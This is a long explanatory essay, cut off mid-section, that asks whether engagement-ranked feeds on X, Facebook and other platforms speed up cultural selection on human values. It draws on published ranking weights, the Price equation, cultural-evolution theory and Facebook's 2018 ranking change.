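# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as accelerated selection on human values

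## How engagement ranking works and what cultural selection is

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees. Social media feeds, video platforms, music services and online shops all use them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that a recommender, unlike a search engine, can work without a query. On most large social platforms, it puts first the items each person is most likely to click, watch, like, share or answer. Those items carry ideas, habits and moral norms, so some researchers treat ranking as a force in cultural evolution because it changes which ideas people encounter and can adopt. The claim that this speeds up selection on human values draws on the engineering of feeds and the study of how culture changes.

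### The path of a post through a feed

The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of its ranking code. A person might open the app an hour after someone posts about a new cycle lane.

The system first gathers candidate posts. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, lists two sources: accounts the person follows, and a global pool that a machine-learning model searches for posts likely to suit her. If she follows the author, the cycle-lane post comes from the first source. Otherwise, the retrieval model has to find it by comparing a numerical profile of her and her recent activity with a similar profile of the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that its writer prepared with AI help, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

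A second model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular person is to react in each of a number of ways. She might like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. X's model makes about sixty such estimates per post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … 

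In this basic form of engagement ranking, the model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The company sets the weights in a configuration file and can change them in an afternoon. Unwelcome reactions, such as a report, have negative weights.

Platforms then apply further rules that can change the order set by the summed scores, a step engineers call re-ranking. On X, according to the same walk-through, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75%. Another step spaces out similar posts. Fifty posts remain, of which the app displays thirty-five, because visibility checks remove some at the end. The platform inserts advertisements last, which can shift the order again.

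Researchers call it amplification if the cycle-lane post now reaches more people than it would have in a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Whatever the person does with the post, even scrolling past it, becomes data for later predictions.

### How a disliked post can come first

Twitter's 2023 code release made public some of the weights in its ranking formula. They are now out of date, but they show how unequally such a formula can value different kinds of engagement. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. In an earlier version of the file, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP, New York University's research centre on social media and politics.

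Suppose post A is a clear account of the cycle lane's route, and post B is a sneer at cyclists that the person dislikes. The probabilities below are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Probability, post A | Points, post A | Probability, post B | Points, post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.06 | 0.810 |
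| Score | | | 0.275 | | 0.830 |

Post B ranks first with three times the score of post A, although the person is ten times more likely to like A and four times more likely to share it. She would reply to B to object to it, but the score doesn't account for the tone of a reply. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever the reply weight is above 2.4.

The example leaves out the large negative terms in Twitter's 2023 formula, which the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, described at the time. These terms could sink a post that annoyed people enough to complain, but a post that annoyed them only enough to argue would rise.

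### What is public about X's ranking now

X did not keep the 2023 code up to date, which Social Media Today criticized in *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* when the company released a rebuilt version in January 2026. A much larger release followed in August 2026. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it included the parameters for weighing different signals, and that X had let outside specialists review the code beforehand.

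*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays Business Insider's reading of the code, in which a like still weighed 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to about 5. A follow weighed about 4, and copying a post's link weighed about 20. Post B would still beat post A under these weights, by 0.32 to 0.19. But if the person and the author of A follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for A, which lifts A to 0.34, putting it ahead of B.

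The "not interested" button matters even more. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model's help, gives the button's August weight as −43.2. At that weight, B loses its lead if the person is about 0.3 percentage points more likely to press the button on B than on A. Mick's latest figures are −55.72 for the button and 0.708 for a like. These are one user's unofficial readings, though the changes fit a system whose settings X can adjust between releases.

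The ratio between two weights is a poor guide to how much the company values one action over another. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and the weighted sum doesn't count likes a post has already received, so Hutchinson's statement that a copied link equals forty likes is a misreading. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also found a comment in the code explaining that the weights make up for how rare an action is. Few people copy links, so without a large weight the prediction would hardly affect the score.

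X has also withheld the systems that use Grok, xAI's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's commentary on the 2023 release, the data matter more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. That still applies today. An outsider with the August release can work out how X combines its predictions, but not what the model has learned about people.

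X may be changing its ranking formula again. Elon Musk, X's owner, has announced one model that predicts more accurately how long people will view a post and another that finds posts they are likely to read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much weight these models' predictions will have relative to the existing signals. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing added only 0.004 points.

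### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement means measured behaviour towards an item, such as clicking, watching, liking, replying or sharing. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why it appeals to engineers. A company may want revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps even some civic good, but these goals don't help a program decide which post to show a particular person at a given moment, because nobody has a good way to trace a single choice to its effect months later. Engagement can guide that choice because every post in every feed yields a measurement within seconds.

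Engagement is also a proxy for revenue, since people who stay longer see more ads. But the link between engagement and revenue is looser than critics sometimes assume. Stray and colleagues observe that a subscription service depends on whether customers stay subscribed, which current systems predict poorly, and that ad-funded services often use a separate recommender to choose ads.

Engagement covers quite different behaviours, and the one a platform ranks by affects which kinds of video it rewards. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. According to the Knight essay, misleading and sexualized thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected watch time. TikTok appears to give much weight to whether people finish a video, which may be one reason very short videos still dominate there.

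Platforms also collect other signals. Some survey people directly, and X's code reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for an occasional survey. Buttons marked "not interested" are closer to a stated preference, meaning what people say they want when asked, than to a click. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that Facebook users who press "Interested" or "Not interested" may get follow-up questions, and that they can write in their own words what they want to see more or less of. A language model interprets the request, and the recommendations change within the same session. Meta presents this as an addition to what it infers from likes, comments and viewing, and gives no figure for how much a written request counts relative to those signals.

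Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo versions of such controls, which did nothing, made users more satisfied, and other research in which people failed to notice the large effects of working controls. They say the field's open problems include designing controls that people actually use and collecting feedback that does not come from behaviour.

### Variants, selection and drift

Researchers in cultural evolution study how a population's ideas and habits change as people learn them from one another. A cultural variant is an idea, norm, value or style that people can learn this way and that has rivals. For example, some office staff answer work messages in the evening, while others leave them until morning. These are two variants of a norm, and researchers call the presence of both variation.

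A newcomer to an office learns how things are done by watching her colleagues. Transmission happens when she takes up one of their habits, even if she copies it inexactly. For example, she may see people answering messages at eight in the evening and conclude that people there answer at any hour. Cultural selection is change in how common the variants of a habit are because people copy or adopt some more than others. Evening answering might spread because newcomers imitate a boss who does it, or because a message that arrives when nobody else is writing gets noticed. A variant's fitness is the number of people who take it up. High fitness doesn't mean that a habit is good, or even that the people who have it want to keep it.

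Drift is change by chance. If the team has six members and the two who wait until morning happen to move to other cities, the morning norm disappears, even though nobody preferred the alternative. Such accidents matter most in small groups because they tend to average out in large ones.

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply this vocabulary to intelligent machines. They define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that people acquire from others, and they list usefulness, popularity and fit with existing practices among the reasons people adopt a variant. They add that a variant's frequency can depend on both how many people choose it and how faithfully they copy it. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates these two effects. They acknowledge a continuing dispute over how far the analogy with genes should go.

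They use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines mediate or generate. In their scheme, image generators and game-playing programs add variation, and chatbots transmit what they have learned from human text. Recommender systems, they argue, add no variation but alter both transmission and selection. A recommender can change the network through which people learn by suggesting whom to follow on X or whom to work with on LinkedIn. It can also show people content directly, either because it resembles what they chose before or because people with similar records chose it. In the office, this would be like a message tool that began to sort threads by their predicted number of replies, so that the newcomer learned the local norms mostly from whoever starts the busiest threads.

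*Machine culture* offers a framework with examples but does not test whether feeds have changed anyone's norms. Its most striking measurement comes from the board game Go, where the quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that invents moves, but it does not show how ranking people's posts affects their norms.

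Recommenders have more visibly changed who reaches whom. The longer Knight essay sorts platforms into three idealized models. In the subscription model, a post goes to the people who follow its author. In the network model, it can travel further if readers keep sharing it. In the algorithmic model, which TikTok's main feed approximates, it goes to whoever is likely to engage with it, and the author's follower count hardly matters. Over two decades, the large platforms have moved from the subscription model towards the algorithmic one, and with each step people's own choices of whom to learn from have mattered less. Even when a feed contains only posts from followed accounts, their order strongly affects which ones people see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw just 30% of the posts in their feeds.

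Not every popular post is a case of selection. The Knight essay includes a simulation in which identical users in an identical network reshare a post with a fixed probability. The post reaches far more people in one run than in the other, and a different part of the network. These differences come from luck alone, which makes them very close to drift. The essay also cites a 2016 attempt to predict how many retweets a tweet would get. The best model explained at most half the variation, and a model that used only information about the tweet's author did almost as well. Anyone who claims that ranking favours a certain kind of content therefore has to show that the content made the difference, rather than the author's following or chance.

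## The argument that engagement ranking speeds up selection on values

A post can spread because of its content, rather than luck or its author's following, without changing anyone's values. The argument that engagement ranking acts on values therefore depends on a causal chain from the order of posts in a feed to what people think is right. The argument has five premises, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

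1. Ranking gives some cultural variants more exposure than they would otherwise get. Audits of X test this by comparing the posts in people's ranked feeds with those in a chronological feed.
2. Producers and audiences copy what gets exposure. Facebook's change to its ranking in 2018 offers a check on producers, and experiments on how people learn from likes and from one another's posts offer a check on ordinary users.
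3. This copying changes people's norms and values as well as their posts. Researchers can test this by altering real users' feeds for some weeks and surveying them afterwards, or by studying whether YouTube changes what its viewers want.
4. The filter rewards attention, whether or not the content is good. If so, people should often tell researchers that they don't want the posts that engagement ranking picks for them, and a feed that ranks by their stated values should look different.
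5. Ranking makes all of this happen faster. A test would have to compare the pace of cultural change with and without ranking, and few societies now offer the second condition.

If all five premises hold, values that hold attention will spread sooner than they would have without ranking, even when they make life worse for the people who adopt them. The third premise is the easiest to overlook. If it is false, ranking can still select posts, but it won't select values. A platform could fill up with hostile posts because ranking favours them and producers imitate them, while its users keep the values they arrived with.

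### Why selection is indifferent to goodness

The fourth premise follows partly from what fitness means, because a count of copies or adopters doesn't measure whether a variant is true, kind or useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence over society, compares this with biology. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, and it produces healthy animals only because health usually helps them reproduce. Likewise, some cultural variants spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission* similarly says that selection for cultural fitness may spread traits that reduce people's survival or number of children, an idea it credits to several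 earlier researchers.

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,087 text memes through more than 460 million Facebook posts between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook had no share button then, so users passed a text on by pasting it into their own status. In 144 of the memes, someone had added a taunt such as "95% of you won't copy this", with praise for the few who would. Variants with the taunt averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for variants overall. The taunt worked regardless of the message it was attached to, and users seem to have carried it from meme to meme, since in 102 of the 144 cases the person who introduced it had used it before or had a friend who had.

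Good values can still spread under selection that is indifferent to goodness. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes research on moral opinion in the United States, where both liberals and conservatives have moved towards positions such as accepting gay marriage and opposing corporal punishment. People can defend these positions by appealing to care and fairness, which both groups value, and how strongly a position was connected to such arguments predicted how public opinion on it changed. The research concerns public opinion rather than feeds, but it is evidence that a value can spread because many people find the case for it convincing. Engagement ranking, however, measures whether people react to a post, and someone persuaded by an argument may not react.

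### The Price equation and a worked example

The Price equation splits any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to alteration in copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

For posts on a feed, the symbols have these meanings:

- z is the trait of a single post. Here it is 1 if the post is hostile and 0 if it isn't.
- z̄ is the average of z, which is the share of posts that are hostile, and Δz̄ is the change in that share from one round of copying to the next.
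- w is a post's fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the average of w over all posts.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if hostile posts leave more copies than others, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if hostility makes no difference.
- Δz, in the second term, is the average difference between a post's copies and the post itself. It is negative if people tone a hostile post down when they pass it on.
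- E is the average over all the original posts. Multiplying Δz by w gives more weight to posts that leave more copies.

Suppose that 10% of posts are hostile, and that an ordinary post leaves one copy on average while a hostile post leaves 1.5. Average fitness is then 1.05, and the covariance between hostility and fitness is 0.045. If every copy is faithful, the second term of the Price equation is zero, and the hostile share rises by 0.045/1.05, or 4.3 percentage points, to 14.3%. The share keeps rising if the advantage lasts.

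| Round | Copied 1.5 times as often | Copied 1.1 times as often | Copied 1.5 times as often, 30% of hostile copies toned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 11.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 12.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 14.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 15.2% | 10% |

In the last column, people turn three in ten hostile copies into ordinary posts. The second term of the equation is then −0.045/1.05, which exactly cancels the first. Selection for hostility continues, because hostile posts still leave more copies than others in every round, but the share of hostile posts stays constant.

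Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, stresses that the equation describes a change that has already happened, and that using it requires knowing who copied whom. It can't predict the next round, because fitness may change in the meantime. The table's later rows therefore assume that the copying advantage stays the same for five rounds. On a real feed, that advantage could change if people tire of hostility or the company reweights its formula.

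A trend in the average doesn't show what caused it either. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with every learner taking five earlier singers as models, and tracked how complex their songs were. In one version, singers of simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners picked their models at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, learners preferred the singers with the most complex songs, but simplified what they copied so much that songs still became simpler. Average complexity fell along nearly the same curve in all three versions, even though selection favoured simple songs in the first, had no direction in the second and favoured complex songs in the third.

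The same confusion can arise with feeds. If hostile posts had no copying advantage, but people made one in twenty ordinary posts hostile as they passed them on, the hostile share would go from 10% to 14.5% in one round. That is almost the same rise as a copying advantage of 1.5 produced. An analyst who saw only the rise couldn't tell whether it came from the feed's ranking or from how users retell posts.

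### Posts are not people

The worked example counts posts, but the argument is about people, and the share of hostile posts can rise while the number of hostile people stays the same. Suppose a hundred people each post once a day, and ten of them are hostile. If those ten begin to post 7.6 times as often as everyone else, hostile posts reach 46% of the total, as they did in the fifth round of the example, without anyone changing their mind.

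New arrivals can have a similar effect. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, cites a study of Reddit in which polarization rose largely because new users were already polarized when they joined. Sharing is also a poor guide to interest, let alone belief. Another study he cites found that people visiting the BBC's website read most about accidents and disasters but most often shared stories about social welfare and about science and technology. Acerbi's explanation is that people share partly to look competent and caring.

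Applying the Price equation to values would require letting z stand for how strongly a person holds a value and w for how much that person influences others. Standard versions sort people into an earlier group that influences and a later group that learns, which fits a feed badly because its users do both at once. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* removes this obstacle by letting the two groups overlap and some links count for more than others. It also acknowledges that the strength of one person's influence on another is often hard to measure. Platforms record likes and reposts in great detail, but these records don't show who changed whose values.

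### Three meanings of "accelerated"

The claim that ranking accelerates selection could mean that ranking makes selection stronger. In the worked example, the copying advantage of hostile posts would rise from 1.1 to 1.5, and they would reach in five rounds a share that would take about 21 rounds at 1.1.

Faster selection could also mean shorter rounds of copying. With an advantage of 1.1, those 21 rounds take about five months if each lasts a week, and three weeks if each lasts a day. There are more rounds in a year, but the selection in each round is no stronger.

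Finally, greater variation could speed up selection. The covariance term depends on how mixed the population is. With the same advantage of 1.5, a variant that makes up 1% of posts gains half a percentage point in a round, whereas one that makes up 50% gains ten points. A feed might also bring more kinds of post into competition. Ranking doesn't create variants, but where an author's follower count hardly matters, as on TikTok, more people's ideas get a chance to spread.

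Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish the speed of cultural change from its direction. They warn that faster change is dangerous in itself, even if people's preferences still decide which variants win, because societies need time to learn to recognize and resist harmful ideas. They are writing about AI systems, but the distinction also applies to feeds. A company could slow selection without changing which posts its ranking favours, for example by limiting how fast any post can spread.

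The best-known measurements of pace come from *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019), which tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in each recorded hour, using a collection of about 43 billion tweets. The average time a hashtag stayed in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 in 2016. Hashtags also rose to their peaks more steeply and fell just as steeply, while the height of the peaks stayed about the same.

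To explain this, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues adapted equations ecologists use for species competing for food. In their model, a topic grows as people imitate existing posts about it. Its growth slows as they get bored from seeing a lot about it recently and as other topics compete for their attention. Raising only the rates at which people produce and consume content reproduced both the steeper slopes and the level peaks. Other changes did not fit, since a shorter public memory made the peaks higher and stronger competition made them lower. Over the same years, the weekly number of tweets containing a top hashtag rose from two million to four million, which fits this explanation.

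This is good evidence that rounds of attention have become shorter, at least for popular topics, but it is no evidence that ranking shortened them, because the model has no term for ranking and the study doesn't compare ranked feeds with unranked ones. A similar speedup appears in phrases in books over a century and in cinema ticket sales over four decades, so part of the trend is much older than engagement ranking. It also appears in Google searches and Reddit discussions, but hardly at all in visits to Wikipedia articles or citations of physics papers. Ranking might have added to the trend on Twitter by leading people to read and post more, but the study can't separate that from everything else that led them to do so. The study also tracks topics, which can come and go every few hours while the values of the people discussing them stay the same.

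In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder gives a reason to expect that selection on values was speeding up before engagement ranking existed. Cultural variants spread faster when people learn from their contemporaries as well as their parents, and faster still when one person can reach many at once, as mass media allow. Feeds have both features, but so did older media, so any acceleration that ranking causes has to be measured relative to those media.

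### Why one might trust cultural selection

Friedrich Hayek, the economist and political philosopher, thought selection on culture could benefit people. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that people follow many rules of conduct, such as respecting property and keeping promises, without understanding everything the rules do for them. He thought the rules spread because groups that followed them prospered and grew. A norm that has survived this process can carry knowledge that is scattered among many people and that no planner could collect or put into words. On this view, someone who discards a norm because its purpose isn't obvious may lose more than they realize.

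Practical customs show how this can work. Vallinder retells a case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich about a party of explorers who ran out of food while crossing Australia in 1860. Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo, and the explorers later found the plant, pounded its seeds, and baked and ate their own bread. They grew weaker, and some of them starved. They had copied the steps whose purpose they could see, but nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic unless the cook follows an elaborate procedure, which local people had worked out by trial and error over many generations.

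Competition between groups also limits harmful norms. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, argued that a norm that badly damages its community tends to disappear when that community loses out to others. Kulveit and colleagues, who report this argument, call the protection imperfect. It applies mainly to severe harm, so a norm that makes people somewhat lonelier or a little more contemptuous of their neighbours could persist for centuries.

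The check also covers more than the collapse of whole societies. Following Henrich, Vallinder lists five ways in which groups compete: they fight, survive hard conditions at different rates, attract or lose migrants, have more or fewer children, and imitate groups that seem successful. His example is early Christianity. According to the sociologist Rodney Stark, norms of care helped Christians survive two great plagues, and a ban on killing infant girls helped their numbers grow. By Stark's figures, the number of Christians rose from about 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, or roughly 40% per decade.

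Hayek's defence depends on what the test measures and how long it lasts. In Stark's example, people lived by a set of norms for centuries, and those norms affected who survived. Engagement ranking scores a post by the reactions it is likely to get, and its effects on readers' friendships or politics over the next ten years come too late to change its reach. The posts that survive this test may well carry knowledge of how to hold attention. Selection is also much faster on a feed. Growth of 40% per decade is close to the 50% advantage in the worked example, so a norm spreading at that rate needs some fifty years for five rounds, while a post can go through five rounds in less than a week.

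This leaves the group-level check in place but delays it. If engagement ranking spread a norm that ruined communities, those communities might still lose members to others or do worse in some visible way, and people might learn from their failure, but by then the norm would have gone through thousands of rounds of copying. Platforms that operate across many countries may weaken the check further by making communities more alike, since it depends on differences between them. The check could fail altogether if AI systems, rather than people, came to carry a culture, because harmful variants would no longer need thriving human communities.

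### Too much selection or too little

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes about cultural evolution, thinks that selection on values has become too weak. A single workshop can test a new tool, but a whole community usually has to share a norm before anyone can learn its effects. Norms are therefore selected slowly, as communities grow and decline. Values have nevertheless changed quickly over the last few centuries, and Hanson attributes much of the change to activists who win arguments inside a culture. Winning those arguments does not show that a new value will help the culture last.

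Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Population biologists use "drift" to mean change by chance, but Hanson also includes changes that activists push for deliberately. Chance still plays a part in his account. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* argues that modern people increasingly inherit abstract goals instead of specific rituals and rules. Abstract values are harder to copy accurately because people have to infer them from what others do, and each person infers something slightly different. These errors might cancel out if many people learned independently from varied examples, but Hanson thinks they often don't, because so many people learn from the same films, songs and famous events. A feed could make this problem worse by showing millions of people the same few viral posts, or might reduce it by showing everyone different posts.

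Hanson's worry is compatible with the fear that ranking selects too strongly, because he means selection between cultures, based on how they fare over generations. Engagement ranking selects between posts by the reactions they get over hours, and a society can have a lot of that with very little selection between cultures. By Hanson's reasoning, a feed would be one more way for values to change without anyone finding out whether the change is good for a community.

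But survival is a strange standard of goodness. A reader's comment under Hanson's post points out that people in 1500 would have been horrified to learn that women would vote and own land, yet few people today wish culture had been frozen then. The group-level check doesn't select for goodness any more than the feed does. It favours norms that help groups persist and expand, and groups have sometimes expanded through war. Someone who objects to engagement ranking because it doesn't select for goodness can't simply appeal to older forms of selection as a moral authority.

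Vallinder defends competition on more modest grounds. Advanced AI might help a future society fix some of its values permanently, and he argues against doing so early. Every past era held values that now look defective, so ours probably does too. People are also bad at designing institutions from scratch, as Henrich has argued, and do better when they try different arrangements and keep the ones that work. Vallinder cites historians who credit Europe's division into rival states with some of its later success, partly because a thinker persecuted in one state could move to another. The case against engagement ranking therefore does not support having a central authority choose the right values and protect them from rivals.

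In Vallinder's argument, however, competition improves things only if people can tell improvements apart from other changes, at least some of the time, and if the process as a whole favours better arrangements. Vallinder reports suggestions from the philosopher William MacAskill, including free speech and fairly free migration, though he warns that free speech alone doesn't guarantee that people consider a wide range of ideas. When people leave a badly run country, we learn something about how it treats them, but we learn much less from a click. Vallinder's reasoning supports a wide variety of both posts and ranking methods, so that people can compare the methods' results and leave the worse ones behind. If every large platform ranks by engagement, people can choose from many posts but have little chance to compare ranking methods.

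### Do people copy online content at all?

All of this assumes that culture on a feed spreads by copying, which Acerbi disputes. He thinks researchers have paid too much attention to why audiences pick things up and too little to why people post. He counts sharing and liking as production, along with writing a post. People use them to manage their reputation, show which side they are on, or join in with what others are doing, and the spread of information is often a by-product. An academic who posts a link to a new paper spreads knowledge, but usually does so to get colleagues to notice the work.

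A difference in what people choose to post can look like an audience preference. Papers by women get less attention on social media than papers by men, but a 2025 study that Acerbi cites found that women were also much less likely to promote their own papers, even after the researchers accounted for academic status and productivity.

Acerbi adds that exact copying explains little about why some posts spread online and others don't, because a platform makes every post equally easy to copy. He argues that in practice people mostly transform what they find to suit their own purposes. His main evidence is Facebook data from Adamic and colleagues. The most copied version of one meme, which began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", appeared in identical form more than 470,000 times. Acerbi treats this as an exception and writes that on average 11 copies in 100 differed from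 the original, a rate he considers extremely high for a digital medium.

The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Adamic and colleagues give 11% as the rate for the health-care meme alone, not as an average over all memes, and they call it modest. Only a handful of memes had rates above 50%, and many of those were games that asked people to add personal details, such as their child's birthweight. The data also come from a time when people copied memes by hand. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that the share button has since made this method obsolete, and the button copies a post exactly. But TikTok's tools for reusing sounds and remixing videos make it easy for people to alter what they pass on, so the Facebook figure is a poor guide to fidelity there too.

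Even if the 11% figure held generally, it wouldn't remove selection. If people tone down 11% of hostile copies in the worked example and never sharpen an ordinary post, a copying advantage of 1.5 still raises the hostile share to about 29% after five rounds, and the share eventually settles near 67%. With an advantage of 1.1, it falls to 8.6% after five rounds. Alteration at this rate can therefore reverse weak selection but only slow strong selection. Acerbi's survey of the evidence gives some reason to think that selection on content is often weak, since models that predict engagement from a post's features typically explain 10 to 20% of the variation, and sometimes much less. However, those percentages don't convert directly into a copying advantage, and Acerbi says that small effects could add up over millions of messages.

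The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Most of the edits that Adamic and colleagues found look neutral, meaning that the popularity of variants fits a model in which every copy is equally likely to be copied again. But some edits helped a meme reach new audiences. Liberals did most of the sharing of the original health-care text. People then wrote joke versions about beer and zombies, some of which appealed across the political spectrum, and versions attacking government health care, which spread mostly among conservatives. These rewrites added new variants that selection could act on.

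Acerbi's account also leaves a clear role for ranking. He calls attention a "meta-goal", because producers need it whatever else they want. They can watch their likes and views in real time, and they adjust what they post. If a ranking formula gives hostile posts more exposure, some producers will write more hostile posts without copying anyone. The second premise then needs rewording to say that people adapt to what gets exposure, by imitation or by their own invention. In the Price equation, part of ranking's effect would move from the selection term to the alteration term, because producers would rework material to get more exposure. A study that measured only which posts people copied would miss that part of the effect.

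His objection is stronger against the idea that ranking pushes everyone in one direction. Communities on the same platform reward different things. Political groups on X favour moralized and partisan posts, but a study of archaeologists on X found that positive news and professional achievements did better than negative or confrontational posts. Jansson similarly argues that people filter new ideas through the beliefs they already hold, so the same post may persuade one person and seem absurd to another. Recommenders that rely on people with similar tastes automate part of this filtering and may strengthen clusters of belief that were already forming. A model with one trait and one fixed copying advantage, like the worked example, might describe a single community over a few rounds, but it can't represent these differences across a whole population.

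Acerbi's account gives the third premise the least support. He argues that researchers too readily assume that exposure to a message changes beliefs, when people more often change their minds after hearing a good argument from someone they trust. He cites research in which a small group of people who already agreed with political misinformation shared almost all of it. If such people are typical, ranking can change how much hostility a platform contains and how often people express their views without changing most of those views.

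## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and what producers made afterwards

After Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018, publishers and political parties told the company that the new formula was pushing them towards more divisive and negative posts. In 2021, leaked documents revealed these complaints and how Facebook's researchers assessed them.

### What Facebook changed

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would focus its main feed, the News Feed, on helping people interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

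Employees discussed another motive internally. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The teams that studied the decline never fully explained it, but they suspected that professionally made content, especially video, was part of the cause.

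Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

On this scale, a post that started an argument could score far higher than one that people simply liked. The online publisher BuzzFeed ran a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have scored 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. Many of the commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed for writing the post or arguing with each other about race.

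Facebook's ranking also used an estimate of how many comments and shares a post would attract as people passed it on. Staff called this estimate "downstream MSI". A post could therefore rise in a person's feed because strangers were likely to comment on it or share it.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users told Facebook's data scientists in a survey that summer that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

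### What publishers and parties told Facebook

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018. He wrote that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He also thought the new ranking favoured junk science, disturbing news and gross images. BuzzFeed depended heavily on Facebook for its audience, so he had a commercial reason to complain.

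The political parties' accounts are more surprising, because the parties were describing their own bad behaviour. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

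Journalists got this testimony from a report by Facebook's researchers, who had spoken to party staff, and the documents don't identify the Polish party. The 80% figure is an estimate by the party's team, not a count of posts. The report also dates from a few weeks before the May 2019 European Parliament elections, when parties may have been attacking each other more anyway.

Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore on publishers' traffic in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. This fits the publishers' complaint that they had lost exposure, but it doesn't suggest that divisive outlets did better, since Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost a much larger share of its traffic than ABC News did.

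The other measurement comes from Constella Intelligence, a digital risk company. It found that the percentage of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period includes the ranking change but began before it, during a national crisis that gave people other reasons to insult each other.

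### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry users. Misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 one of the data scientists proposed limiting "deep reshares", in which the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

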